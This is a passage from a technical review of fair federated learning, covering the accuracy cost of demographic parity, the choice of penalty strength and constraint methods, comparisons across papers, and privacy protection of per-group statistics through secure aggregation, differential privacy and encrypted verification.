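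| FedMinMax | Average loss for each group | None | Groups with low losses |
| FedIDA | None | λ | Common combinations at each client |
| EquFL | None | γ | Nothing |

FedFB lowers some clients' influence indirectly. The server still weights each model by the client's number of records, but a bank whose customers mostly belong to a down-weighted combination trains on a smaller loss, so its update moves the shared model less.

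FairFed directly lowers the weight of some clients, and these may be the ones with an unusual demographic mix. A bank that serves mainly a minority could have less influence on every prediction, including those unrelated to the parity gap. Ezzeldin and colleagues' results do not show such harm on average. On Adult, when clients differed most, the standard deviation of accuracy across clients was 8.2 points with FedAvg and 6.4 with FairFed, and on COMPAS it hardly changed. They did not report whether the clients that lost weight were the same ones whose accuracy fell.

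## Penalty strength and the cost in accuracy

Raising the penalty strength λ narrows the parity gap and usually makes the model less accurate. How much accuracy is lost depends on the federation's population as well as its training method. If outcome rates differ between groups, even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would have to make mistakes to reach parity.

### Why parity costs accuracy

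A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is favourable. Suppose 20% of a federation's loan applicants belong to group 0, with a base rate of 30%, and 80% belong to group 1, with a base rate of 50%. A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who would repay, so it approves 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a parity gap of 0.20.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups. If that rate is above a group's base rate of repayment, the lender approves some people who would default, and if it is below, the lender rejects some who would repay. The table gives the smallest possible error at three shared approval rates.

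| Common approval rate | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Total error, 20/80 split | Total error, 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

With the 20/80 split, the most accurate common approval rate is 50%. The total error is then 4%, all of it in group 0, where one person in five receives a loan that they will not repay. If the groups are the same size, every common rate between 30% and 50% gives the same minimum error of 10%.

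The loss in accuracy also differs between clients. If the base rates are the same at every bank, a bank whose customers are 90% group 0 has an error of 0.9 × 20% = 18%, while a bank whose customers are 10% group 0 has an error of 2%. Both use the same model, and the global penalty depends only on the totals across all banks.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on these grounds. It rules out the perfect predictor, which they thought could hardly be discriminatory because it matches the actual outcomes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on the cost. They proved that for any model

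error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − parity gap

The proof uses the fact that a group's error rate is at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate. At parity the approval rates are equal, so the two distances add up to at least the difference in base rates. In the example the sum is 20 percentage points in every row of the table, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. The bound does not depend on the groups' sizes, so it accounts for errors in a small group that may barely affect overall accuracy.

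When the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and a perfect predictor already satisfies parity. This is the case in the artificial data that Rychener and colleagues used to test function tracking.

Enforcing parity can make an imperfect model less accurate even when base rates are equal. Suppose both groups are the same size and have a base rate of 40%, but the available features predict repayment perfectly in group 1 and not at all in group 0. The most accurate model approves 40% of group 1 and nobody in group 0, for an error rate of 40% in group 0. The most accurate way to reach parity is to approve a random 40% of group 0, which raises the error rate there to 48%. Better data on group 0 would remove this loss of accuracy, but it would not remove a difference in base rates.

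### The pull toward the majority group's rate

In the 20/80 example, the common rate that loses the least accuracy is the larger group's base rate. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) generalized this in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*. They proved that if the features and the sensitive attribute fully determine the outcome, and one group makes up more than half of the data, the most accurate model with exact parity gives every group the majority group's base rate.

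If the model only has to come close to parity, each group's approval rate can differ from the majority's base rate by at most (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) · ε. Here ε is the limit on the disparity measure, which for two groups is twice the parity gap, and the majority's share of the data is 1/2 + δ. With an 80% majority, δ is 0.3 and the factor is about 1.3. With a 51% majority, the factor is 25.5, so the bound is almost uninformative, in line with the equal-sized groups above. Lei and colleagues also proved weaker versions for other penalties and for uncertain outcomes, but could not check the extra assumptions on their real datasets.

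Their experiments show the same effect in trained neural networks. They resampled Adult and COMPAS so that one group made up 80% of the records, and added a penalty on the parity gap. The table gives the share of each group that received a negative prediction, which means low income on Adult and no reoffending on COMPAS.

| Dataset and group | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, men (80%) | 74.0% | 75.0% |
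| Adult, women (20%) | 92.3% | 77.3% |
| COMPAS, non-white defendants (80%) | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| COMPAS, white defendants (20%) | 74.7% | 49.0% |

The majority's rate changed by at most one point, while the minority's moved almost all the way to the majority's. On COMPAS, the penalty closed the gap by predicting that many more white defendants would reoffend, and the predictions for non-white defendants hardly improved. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on COMPAS and 1.9 on Adult, so a reader who saw only accuracy and the gap would think the correction did little harm.

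The penalty affects clients with many members of the minority group most. Lei and colleagues divided the Adult dataset among four clients with 3,000 training records each. Women made up 80% of the records at client 1 and 20% at the others.

| Training | Accuracy, client 1 | Accuracy, clients 2–4 | Parity gap, client 1 | Parity gap, clients 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.5% | 90.3% | 20.8 | 20.6 |
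| FedAvg with parity penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Client alone, with parity penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| FedAvg with penalty and group reweighting | 79.3% | 89.6% | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The penalty lowered client 1's accuracy by nearly eight points and the other clients' by less than half a point. Client 1 would have been better off training a fair model by itself, so it had little reason to join. This experiment appears to average models that the clients trained with penalties on their own data, so it does not directly test a global penalty. But the base-rate arithmetic applies to any method that reaches global parity.

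The last row of the table shows Lei and colleagues' remedy, which lets the group weights move during training, within limits, from the true proportions toward the mix on which the model does worst. This is similar to FedMinMax's reweighting, with a parity penalty added. Giving the majority group less weight reduces its pull on the other group's rate. In the pooled COMPAS test, the negative rates met at about 62%, roughly midway between the original 46.0% and 74.7%, and accuracy fell by another 0.8 points. The method spreads the change between the groups, but someone must still choose how far the weights may move.

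### Reading an accuracy–gap curve

Developers most commonly choose λ with a sweep. They train one model for each of several values, measure each model's accuracy and global parity gap on held-out records, and plot the results as a curve. The server can calculate both measures from the clients' counts.

Zhao and Gordon published such a sweep for Adult, with men and women as the groups. They trained a second network to guess a person's sex from the main network's internal features and penalised the main network when the guesses were good. Their coefficient ρ corresponds to λ.

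| ρ | Overall error (%) | Sum of the two groups' errors (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 5 reduces the gap by 15.7 points and increases the error by only 0.9. Raising it from 5 to 50 increases the error by another 3.5 points and reduces the gap by 0.4, which is less than the sampling error of a gap measured on 15,060 test records (about 0.7 points). Most developers would therefore stop near 5. The model with ρ = 0.1 has a larger gap and a higher error than the model without a penalty.

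The curve starts flat because an imperfect model scores many people near its threshold. If the model gives someone a 45% chance of a favourable outcome and the score is reliable, approving rather than rejecting them raises the expected error by only 0.10. Once the decisions near the threshold have changed, the next ones involve people whose outcomes are more certain, so each adds more error. With a perfect predictor, every changed decision is an error, so in the 20/80 example the curve is a straight line and closing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.2 points.

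A curve should also be compared with a model that predicts a low income for everyone. In Zhao and Gordon's data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income, this model has no parity gap and an error of about 24.6%, so a fair model is only useful if its error is well below that. Under their bound, the two groups' errors must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points at parity. The sum is far higher for all five models, because income predictions are imperfect even without a parity requirement.

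A value of λ that works in one federation may not work in another. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap and the predictor in the base-rate example is perfect. The best trade-off leaves a gap of s / (2λ), where s is the smaller group's proportion of the data, as long as this is less than the original gap of 0.20. With s = 0.2, λ = 2 leaves a gap of 0.05. If the smaller group makes up 40% of the data, the same λ leaves a gap of 0.10, because changing the same fraction of decisions in a larger group lowers overall accuracy more.

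With the plain gap as the penalty, some gaps cannot be reached at any λ. In the 20/80 example, closing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and reduces the penalty by λ points. The best model keeps the whole gap for λ below 0.2 and removes the whole gap for λ above 0.2, so a lender that would tolerate a gap of 0.05 cannot get it by adjusting λ. Real curves bend, so the jump is rarely this extreme, but the problem does arise in practice. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. Every penalty strength in the sweep either missed this target or overshot it and lost accuracy.

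### Fixing a tolerated gap

Instead of choosing λ, the developers can choose the largest gap they will accept, ε, and let training find the strength. They then minimise the prediction loss subject to

parity gap ≤ ε

and λ becomes a multiplier that the server updates as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + γ · (parity gap − ε))

λ usually starts at zero, and the step size γ sets how fast it changes. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and a current gap of 0.20, λ rises by 0.075. If the gap later falls to 0.03, λ drops by 0.01, and the model can recover some accuracy.

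Setting a tolerance means people have to justify the size of the gap instead of the value of λ. A bank's managers or its regulator can discuss whether a gap of five points is acceptable, whereas λ = 2 means nothing outside one particular training run. The final value of λ is still informative because it approximates the slope of the accuracy–gap curve at the chosen point. In the 20/80 example, λ settles at 0.2 because tightening the tolerance by one point would lower accuracy by 0.2 points.

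The basic update can make training swing back and forth. In the example, a plain penalty removes either none of the gap or all of it, so a model that fully adapted to each new λ would jump between the two as λ crossed 0.2. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, use an older technique that adds a squared term to steady the process. If g is the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance, or zero if it does not, each step is

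λ ← λ + γ · g

θ ← θ − η · (∇L + λ∇g + c · g∇g)

where η is the learning rate and c is the weight of the squared term. With c = 2 and γ = 0.5, and a model that fully adapts between updates, the gap in the 20/80 example is 0.150 at first, 0.125 after one update and 0.106 after two. After ten updates it is 0.056, and λ is 0.189. Because g is never negative, λ cannot fall in this version, but the correction stops whenever the gap is within the tolerance.

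The server needs the gradient of the loss, each group's total of the fairness measure, the gradients of those totals and the group counts. With two groups, each client sends three model-sized vectors and a few numbers. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say that their method cannot be combined with FedAvg's many local steps, so the clients compute gradients only once per round. FedGFT might need less communication. Its server already calculates the signed gap in every round, so the server could also update λ and send λ · C in place of C, without any extra messages. Wang and colleagues instead kept λ fixed during training.

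Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues constrained equal opportunity, so their experiments are weak evidence about demographic parity. In federated training on Adult without added noise, the constraint reduced the equal opportunity gap from 12.1 to 3.6 points but the demographic parity gap only from 12.2 to 10.8. Accuracy did not fall (85.5%, against 85.1% without the constraint). The equal opportunity gap stayed above the tolerance ε of 2 points. They had checked the tolerance on the clients taking part in training, while the reported gap comes from test data. The tolerance also limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so two groups could differ by up to 2ε. A federation that must meet a limit on the gap should therefore set ε below that limit.

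Some methods cap the multiplier. *FedPF* (2025) gives each client its own fairness tolerance and its own multipliers, and caps the sum of the multipliers so that training converges. A cap also stops λ from growing until the model treats everyone alike, which always achieves parity. But if the cap is too low, the penalty can't enforce the tolerance. In the 20/80 example, a plain penalty with λ capped at 0.1 would not reduce the gap at all.

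### Switching between the loss and the constraint

Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, do without λ. In each round, their server works on either the prediction loss or the parity gap, depending on the current size of the gap:

1. The server sends the model to a random set of clients, which return the statistics needed to estimate the global gap.
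2. If the estimate is within the tolerance, the server announces a loss round. Otherwise it announces a constraint round.
3. A second random set of clients computes the gradient of the loss or of the gap, as announced, and the server takes one step with the average.

The second set of clients has to be drawn separately. If both sets were the same, the constraint rounds would tend to use clients whose records happened to show a large gap, which would bias the updates.

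In effect, the proportion of constraint rounds replaces λ. If one round in six is a constraint round and all steps are the same size, the model moves on average as it would with λ = 0.2, the multiplier in the 20/80 example. This proportion adjusts automatically, because a constraint round runs only when the model's gap is too large.

The weak point is the estimate, because an error in it can send a whole round in the wrong direction. In the parity test, five clients with 128 records each provide the estimate. If a third of those 640 people belong to the smaller group and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, half of the 5-point tolerance. Differences between clients add to this. Upadhyay and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the gap:

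- **Direct switching** uses only the current round's measurement.
- **Momentum** averages the measurement with earlier ones. This reduces the noise, but the earlier measurements describe older models.
- **STORM** also has the clients measure the previous model on the same records, and uses the difference to bring the old estimate up to date.

Suppose the previous estimate was 0.06, the new measurement is 0.03, and the same records give 0.04 for the previous model. Suppose also that new measurements have a weight of 0.2, as in the parity test. Direct switching uses 0.03 and starts a loss round. Momentum gives 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.054, which is above the tolerance, so it starts a constraint round. STORM gives 0.03 + 0.8 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.046 and starts a loss round.

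Upadhyay and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of clients and records per round, direct switching leaves an error that more rounds cannot remove. Halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many rounds with momentum and about eight times as many with STORM. These results require a convex constraint that is an average of the clients' own values. A neural network's parity gap is neither convex nor such an average, so the theory does not cover the parity test.

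That test used the Adult dataset with ten clients, five of them active per round, a tolerance of 0.05 and 500 rounds, repeated three times. The clients returned average scores per group, and the server used these to calculate the global gap. Momentum and STORM reached the lowest loss while staying within the tolerance, and matched a version that used all the clients' data in every round. Direct switching, FedAvg with a penalty, and an established pooled method kept the gap smaller than the tolerance required and ended with a higher loss.

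Upadhyay and colleagues call the difficulty of choosing a penalty a "tuning curse", because small penalties miss the target and large ones slow training. But they tried only three penalty strengths, each ten times the last, and a finer sweep would probably have narrowed the difference. They also tuned the learning rate and momentum weight of their own switching method, so it does not remove the need for tuning. They wrote that no established federated baseline existed and left out FedGFT, which penalises the same difference in average scores. They reported the parity results only as curves of the loss and the gap in average scores, so the effect on accuracy and on the gap in decisions is unknown. In *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues apply switching to the worst-off client instead of the average,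 and include a fair-classification test.

### Accuracy measured against biased labels

All these losses in accuracy are calculated by treating the recorded outcomes as correct. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that the records may contain past discrimination. A model would then score as more accurate for repeating that discrimination, and the supposed trade-off would be between fairness and reproducing past unfairness.

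In the base-rate example, suppose 50% of group 0 would in fact repay, but biased officials wrongly recorded 20% of the group as bad risks, which produced the base rate of 30%. A model that approves exactly the people who would repay makes no mistakes and satisfies parity, but measured against the records it has a 20% error in group 0 and a total error of 4%.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that some ideal, unbiased distribution of the data always exists for which the same classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even if it shows a trade-off on the biased data. The real population may not match that distribution. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark, provides stronger evidence from a school-performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels, but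 when they were tested on unbiased labels, accuracy rose as fairness improved, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse. *How to be fair?* (2024) likewise calls the trade-off false when the dataset used to measure it is biased.

But parity corrects the approval rate without identifying the people with false records. In the example, a model that matches the records rejects 20% of group 0 by mistake. Suppose the penalty makes it approve another 20% of the group, but the features cannot separate the people with false records from those who would default. Only two in seven of the new approvals then go to people who would repay, and the true error in group 0 rises from 20% to about 29%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) examines when training on biased data with a fairness constraint recovers the right classifier. One of its proofs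 assumes that the right classifier satisfies demographic parity and that every person's outcome is close to certain given their features, neither of which is safe to assume for loans.

The objection is therefore stronger where there is evidence of bias in the labels than where the groups' outcomes really differ. Such evidence is scarce. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers often admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias, and it adapts a technique from psychology to detect the bias when some reliable outcomes are available. If the bias can be estimated, another option is to correct the training data, as *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes. In a federation this may work better than a stronger penalty, because the banks' records may differ in how biased they are, while a global penalty applies the same correction to all.

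### Why results from different papers cannot be compared

Many of the papers test on Adult and report an accuracy and a parity gap, which makes it tempting to rank their methods. Ordinary FedAvg, with no fairness method at all, shows why this fails:

| Experiment | Clients | FedAvg accuracy | FedAvg gap (points) | What the gap compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 79.8–81.4% | 2.9–4.8 | White and non-white people |
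| Zeng and colleagues | 2 | 82.9% | 15.3 | Any group's rate with the overall rate |
| Lei and colleagues | 4 | 82.5% and 90.3% | 20.8 and 20.6 | Women and men, within each client |
| Han, Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 84.2% | 21.3 | The two most different of four groups |

A method that left a 5-point gap would be a large improvement in the last row but worse than no method in the first. The definition of the groups explains much of the difference, but the way the data is split among clients also matters. Researchers who simulate clients choose how many to create and how to distribute the groups and outcomes among them. These choices affect FedAvg's accuracy, how far the clients' models drift apart during a round, and how much a fairness method can improve.

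The minimum error under demographic parity also depends on the proportions of the groups. With Zhao and Gordon's base rates for Adult, where women are about a third of the records, any predictor that satisfies parity has an error of at least 6.4%. If women made up 20%, as in the pooled test by Lei and colleagues, the minimum would be 3.9%. Any method would therefore appear to lose less accuracy with the smaller share of women.

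The penalty strengths are not comparable either, because λ multiplies a different quantity in each paper. In Wang and colleagues' paper it multiplies the gap in average scores, in Zhao and Gordon's it multiplies how well a network guesses a person's sex, and in *pFedFair* (2025) it multiplies a measure of statistical dependence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute.

Even within one paper, a single accuracy and gap for each method may not be enough to show which is better. On Adult with nearly identical clients, FedGFT had the smaller gap but FairFed was slightly more accurate. To rank them, researchers would have to run both methods over a range of settings on the same clients, records and random splits, and compare their accuracies at the same gap.

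## Protecting the per-group statistics

Every method that measures the global parity gap needs clients to report on their groups. FedGFT uses approval counts or total scores, FedFB uses group losses, and function tracking uses a sample of individual scores. The records stay with the clients, but the reports can reveal a client's demographic mix and, in a small group, the prediction for one person.

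### What the reports reveal

The group counts that clients send before training directly reveal each client's demographic mix. Rychener and colleagues regard sharing these counts as generally uncontroversial. This is reasonable for hospitals that serve a known area, but a lender may not want competitors to learn that only 5% of its customers belong to an ethnic minority.

Approval counts can also reveal individual predictions. If the model approves everyone in a group or no one, the report shows the prediction for every member. Otherwise, an observer can learn one person's prediction by comparing two reports that differ only by that person. Suppose a bank applies a fixed model every month and reports approving 7 of its 12 minority customers in March and 8 of 13 in April. If the only change is one new customer, the model approved that customer.

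Such comparisons are less certain during training because the model changes from round to round. But the server has every version of the model, so if it knows a person's other features, it can often calculate the model's prediction for them and use the reports to infer their group. For example, if the model approves a new customer and the minority's approval count rises by one, the customer probably belongs to the minority.

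A client can reveal its counts for both groups even if it sends the server only one number. Suppose a federation has 10,000 records, 4,123 of women and 5,877 of men, and each client calculates its FedGFT statistic from approvals. The statistic is then a known constant times 5,877 × U − 4,123 × V, where U and V are the numbers of women and men the client approved. Two different pairs of counts give the same value only if their values of U differ by at least 4,123. The server can therefore work out both counts for any client with fewer than 4,123 women. This exact method fails when clients use total scores, as they do in FedGFT's training, because scores are not whole numbers.

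### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' reports. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. Suppose three banks approved 40, 25 and 5 women. Banks 1 and 2 share the number 317, banks 1 and 3 share 842, and banks 2 and 3 share 105.

| Bank | True count | Masked report |
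|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 + 317 + 842 = 1,199 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 − 317 + 105 = −187 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 − 842 − 105 = −942 |
| Sum | 70 | 70 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns that the banks approved 70 women but not how many each bank approved. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each masked report looks completely random.

This suits FedGFT and FedFB, which need only sums, but not function tracking.

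The sum remains visible, and in a small federation it may reveal a client's report. In the admissions example, department A knows its own statistic, 0.32, and receives the constant −0.96 from the server. It can halve the constant to get the global gap of −0.48 and then calculate department B's statistic, −1.28. In a larger federation, all the clients but one could work together to calculate the remaining client's statistic in the same way. The server can also learn a report if it collects a total from ten banks and then a total from nine of them for the same model, because the difference is the tenth bank's report.

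### Coarse messages

Rounding reduces the information in each report. FedFB's 10-bit messages, for example, can take only 1,024 values. Rounding would prevent the server from recovering two counts from one FedGFT statistic, because that calculation needs many exact digits.

Rounding approval counts to 10 bits does little to protect small groups. A group of ten has only 11 possible counts, so 10 bits are enough to send the exact number. In a group of 100,000, neighbouring rounded values are about 98 people apart, so one person usually makes no difference to the message. But a person who tips the count over a rounding boundary does change it, and an observer who knows the other records could see this. Rounding therefore does not guarantee privacy for any particular person.

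### Noise and the privacy budget

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. A randomised procedure has privacy budget ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. (In the previous section, ε was the tolerated parity gap.) At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more protection. A weaker version allows a small probability, δ, that the limit fails.

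One person can change an approval count by at most 1. To protect the count, a client can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1 this is about 1.4 people, however large the group is. The effect on the approval rate is 1.4 divided by the group's size, if the size is already known:

| Group size | Noise in the rate, one report | Noise in the rate, each of 20 reports |
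|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0028 |

In the last column, the client splits the same total budget equally over 20 rounds. Each report has a budget of 0.05, so its noise is 20 times as large. For the group of ten, the noise is larger than the range of possible rates.

Noise of this size can push the fairness correction in the wrong direction. With two groups of 1,000 and 20 rounds, the noise in the parity gap has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the true gap is 0.05, the measured gap has the wrong sign in about 9% of rounds. These errors tend to average out over training, but the final report, which is used to check whether the model meets its target, is just as noisy.

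For long training runs, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* reduces the noise by using a tighter standard formula, in which the total budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds in exchange for a small δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula helps only after about 28 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds with a total budget of 1, the noise is about 170 times what a single report would need, instead of 1,000 times.

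The error also depends on who adds the noise. Suppose 100 clients have ten women each. If every client adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14, or 0.014 in the approval rate of all 1,000 women. If a trusted server instead sums the true counts and adds the noise once, the error is 0.0014. Clients can come close to this accuracy without trusting the server if each adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides the individual reports. The protection then depends on enough clients adding their shares.

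In all these versions, the noise protects each individual but does not hide a client's demographic mix. A bank with 9,000 men and 1,000 women would still report almost exactly those numbers. Hiding the mix would require enough noise to mask the bank's whole contribution.

### Noise on shared scores

Function tracking needs individual scores, so clients add noise to each score before sharing it. Rychener and colleagues proved that, averaged over the noise, this is equivalent to using a different kernel, the function that measures how similar two scores are. If ξ is the noise, the new kernel is

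K̃(s, t) = E[K(s, t + ξ)]

The noise spreads each shared score over nearby values, so the new kernel is smoother. If the original kernel is a bell curve with a width of 0.1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the new kernel is a bell curve with a width of √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. Training is still unbiased at the start of each round, but with respect to a penalty that is less sensitive to small differences between scores.

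The result applies when the kernel depends only on the difference between two scores and the noise follows a distribution such as the Laplace or normal. The condition on the kernel also implies that it is bounded. The result does not cover min(s, t), the kernel in the earlier worked example.

When there is a lot of noise, function tracking loses its main advantage over FedGFT. If a bell-shaped kernel has a width w much larger than the range of the scores, the squared discrepancy is approximately the squared difference between the groups' average scores, divided by w². The penalty then nearly ignores cases like the earlier one, where women and men had the same average score but approval rates 50 percentage points apart.

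The noise could easily be large enough to blur most of the score distribution. A score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so Laplace noise for one score at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4, more than the entire range. Sampling helps, because most people's scores are never shared. Suppose clients secretly choose about 50 of 10,000 women at random in each of 20 rounds. A total privacy budget of 1 then requires noise of about 0.6 per score, which would still blur most of the distribution. The noise also hides only the score, not the person's group, because clients report women's and men's scores separately.

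### PUFFLE: noise with an automatic penalty strength

Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, combine differential privacy with a parity penalty whose strength adjusts itself. The developers choose a target gap T, and each client calculates its own λ, which lies between 0 and 1. The client then trains on

(1 − λ) · gradient of the prediction loss + λ · gradient of the parity gap

At λ = 1 it ignores the prediction loss. A given λ corresponds to a penalty strength of λ/(1 − λ) in the notation of the earlier sections.

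In the first round λ starts at 0, because an untrained model usually has almost no parity gap. In later rounds it starts at 0 if the client's gap is within the target T and at 1 if it is not. After each batch, the client subtracts the measured gap from T and adds the result to a running total in which older values count less. It lowers λ when this total is positive and raises it when negative.

The running total makes λ slow to react. Suppose T is 0.05 and the total keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. If the first batch has a gap of 0.20 and every later one has a gap of 0.03, λ stays at 1 until the seventh batch, so the client keeps correcting a gap that is already within the target.

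PUFFLE spends its privacy budget in three places:

- **Training.** The client limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to the total.
- **Updating λ.** The client adds noise to the gap it measures on each batch.
- **Reporting statistics.** The client adds noise to its counts of favourable predictions for each group, which it sends to the server in every round it takes part in. It reports group sizes only once.

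The three privacy budgets add up to the total. The second use is difficult because Corbucci and colleagues assume that one record can change the value by up to 1. The noise may therefore be much larger than a target such as 0.05, so the running total has to average it out.

The server adds up the counts and sends every selected client each group's approval rate across the clients that reported. A client with records only for women can then compare its own rate with the rate for men elsewhere. Other clients, however, use the gap in their own batches, so for them PUFFLE is largely a local penalty and would leave the college's gap in the admissions example unchanged. Corbucci and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the method cannot handle a federation in which half the clients favour women and half favour men.

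The PUFFLE experiments on CelebA used 150 simulated clients and a privacy budget of ε = 5. The ordinary federated model had a parity gap of about 0.17. The table shows the drop in accuracy compared with that model.

| Target gap | Accuracy drop, fixed λ | Accuracy drop, automatic λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6% | 8% |
| 0.09 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.04 | 11% | 17% |

Adjusting λ automatically was not consistently better than using a fixed value. Developers must still tune how fast λ reacts, which Corbucci and colleagues did by training many models. The stated privacy budget covers one training run, so it does not appear to include the privacy loss from this search.

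The accuracy drops were only one or two points smaller when measured against a model with privacy noise but no fairness penalty, so most of the loss came from the parity penalty or its interaction with the noise. The worst drop was 21% on Dutch, a census dataset with about 400 records per client, and 1.4% on US census data with about 33,000 per client. Larger clients need less noise per record, which probably explains part of the difference.

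The guarantee is also fairly weak. At ε = 5, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of 148. Corbucci and colleagues set δ to about one divided by the number of records at the smallest client. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could meet a δ of that size, so a much smaller value would be safer.

### Do privacy and parity conflict?

*FedPF* (2025) examines how adding privacy noise to the sensitive attribute makes the gap between groups harder to measure. Each client keeps a person's recorded group with some probability and otherwise replaces it with another group. With two groups and ε = 1, the client keeps the recorded group 73% of the time.

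If the groups are equally large, this shrinks the measured gap to 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 of its true size, so a gap of 0.20 measures as about 0.09. At ε = 0.1, the same gap measures as about 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would appear acceptable at any ε below about 0.51.

*FedPF* gives a formula for the privacy budget below which noise hides a violation, but the formula uses 0.73 as the fraction of the gap that remains after noise, when the correct fraction is 0.46. Under this formula, even completely random group labels would leave half the gap visible, which is impossible. In this example, the formula gives a negative threshold, which would mean that no amount of noise could hide the gap.

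This kind of concealment is avoidable because the federation knows how often the labels change, so it can divide the measured gap by 0.46 and get the right answer on average. The correction increases the random error, so the federation needs about 4.7 times as many people for the same precision. The published *FedPF* algorithm appears to use the altered labels without this correction. It also draws new labels for every batch, so the privacy loss accumulates unless clients reuse their first draw.

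The experiments used six clients and compared age groups on Adult. The table shows how the remaining gap, averaged over three runs, changed as the budget increased.

| ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.396 | 0.368 |

Accuracy stayed at about 84% throughout. The gap nearly doubled under strict privacy, which supports the idea that privacy and fairness conflict. According to the abstract, *FedPF* had the least discrimination of all methods even under strict privacy, but in the results it placed second at the two smallest budgets. At ε = 0.01 the labels are almost random, so the fairness constraint can't have contributed much. The standard deviations were around 0.2 in most cases, too large to rank the methods reliably at the strict budgets.

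The conflict between privacy and accurate measurement therefore depends mainly on sample size. A federation with thousands of people in each group can report a useful estimate of the parity gap under a reasonable privacy budget. If one group has only a few dozen people, the federation has to accept either weak privacy or an unreliable estimate, so small minorities are the hardest to protect from both disclosure and unfairness.

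### Checking a parity claim from outside

A regulator may want proof that a shared model satisfies demographic parity, and the clients may not want to disclose their counts. CryptoFair-FL, the protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026), works as follows:

1. Each client counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions for each group, which gives four numbers, and adds Laplace noise.
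2. It encrypts them with a scheme that allows others to add encrypted numbers without reading them.
3. An aggregator adds the clients' encrypted counts.
4. A required number of clients cooperate to decrypt the four totals, and a verifier uses these to calculate the global parity gap.

The verifier never sees any single client's counts. In a test with hospital records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, the gap in predicted deaths between white and non-white patients was 23.1 points with FedAvg, 14.2 with local fair training and 3.1 with CryptoFair-FL. One check took 13 seconds with ten clients and about three minutes with 100, so computing time is not a serious obstacle for a federation of institutions.

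Dishonest clients are a harder problem. The protocol requires a proof that each count lies between 0 and the client's number of records, but a false count can satisfy that. In the loan example, a bank that reported 200 approved women instead of 120 would make its parity gap disappear and still pass the check. Stronger evidence would have to show that the client got the count by applying the agreed model to real records, and cryptography alone cannot establish that the records are real.

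Publishing the gap in every round also creates a privacy risk. In the same experiments, an attack that used the published gaps to guess sensitive attributes succeeded 81% of the time without protection and 49% with added noise, about the same as random guessing. These results do not support the success rate below 5% given in the abstract. The privacy formula is also doubtful, because ε falls in proportion to the number of clients while the combined noise grows only with the square root of that number. The formula therefore overstates the protection in large federations.

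### Clients without the sensitive attribute

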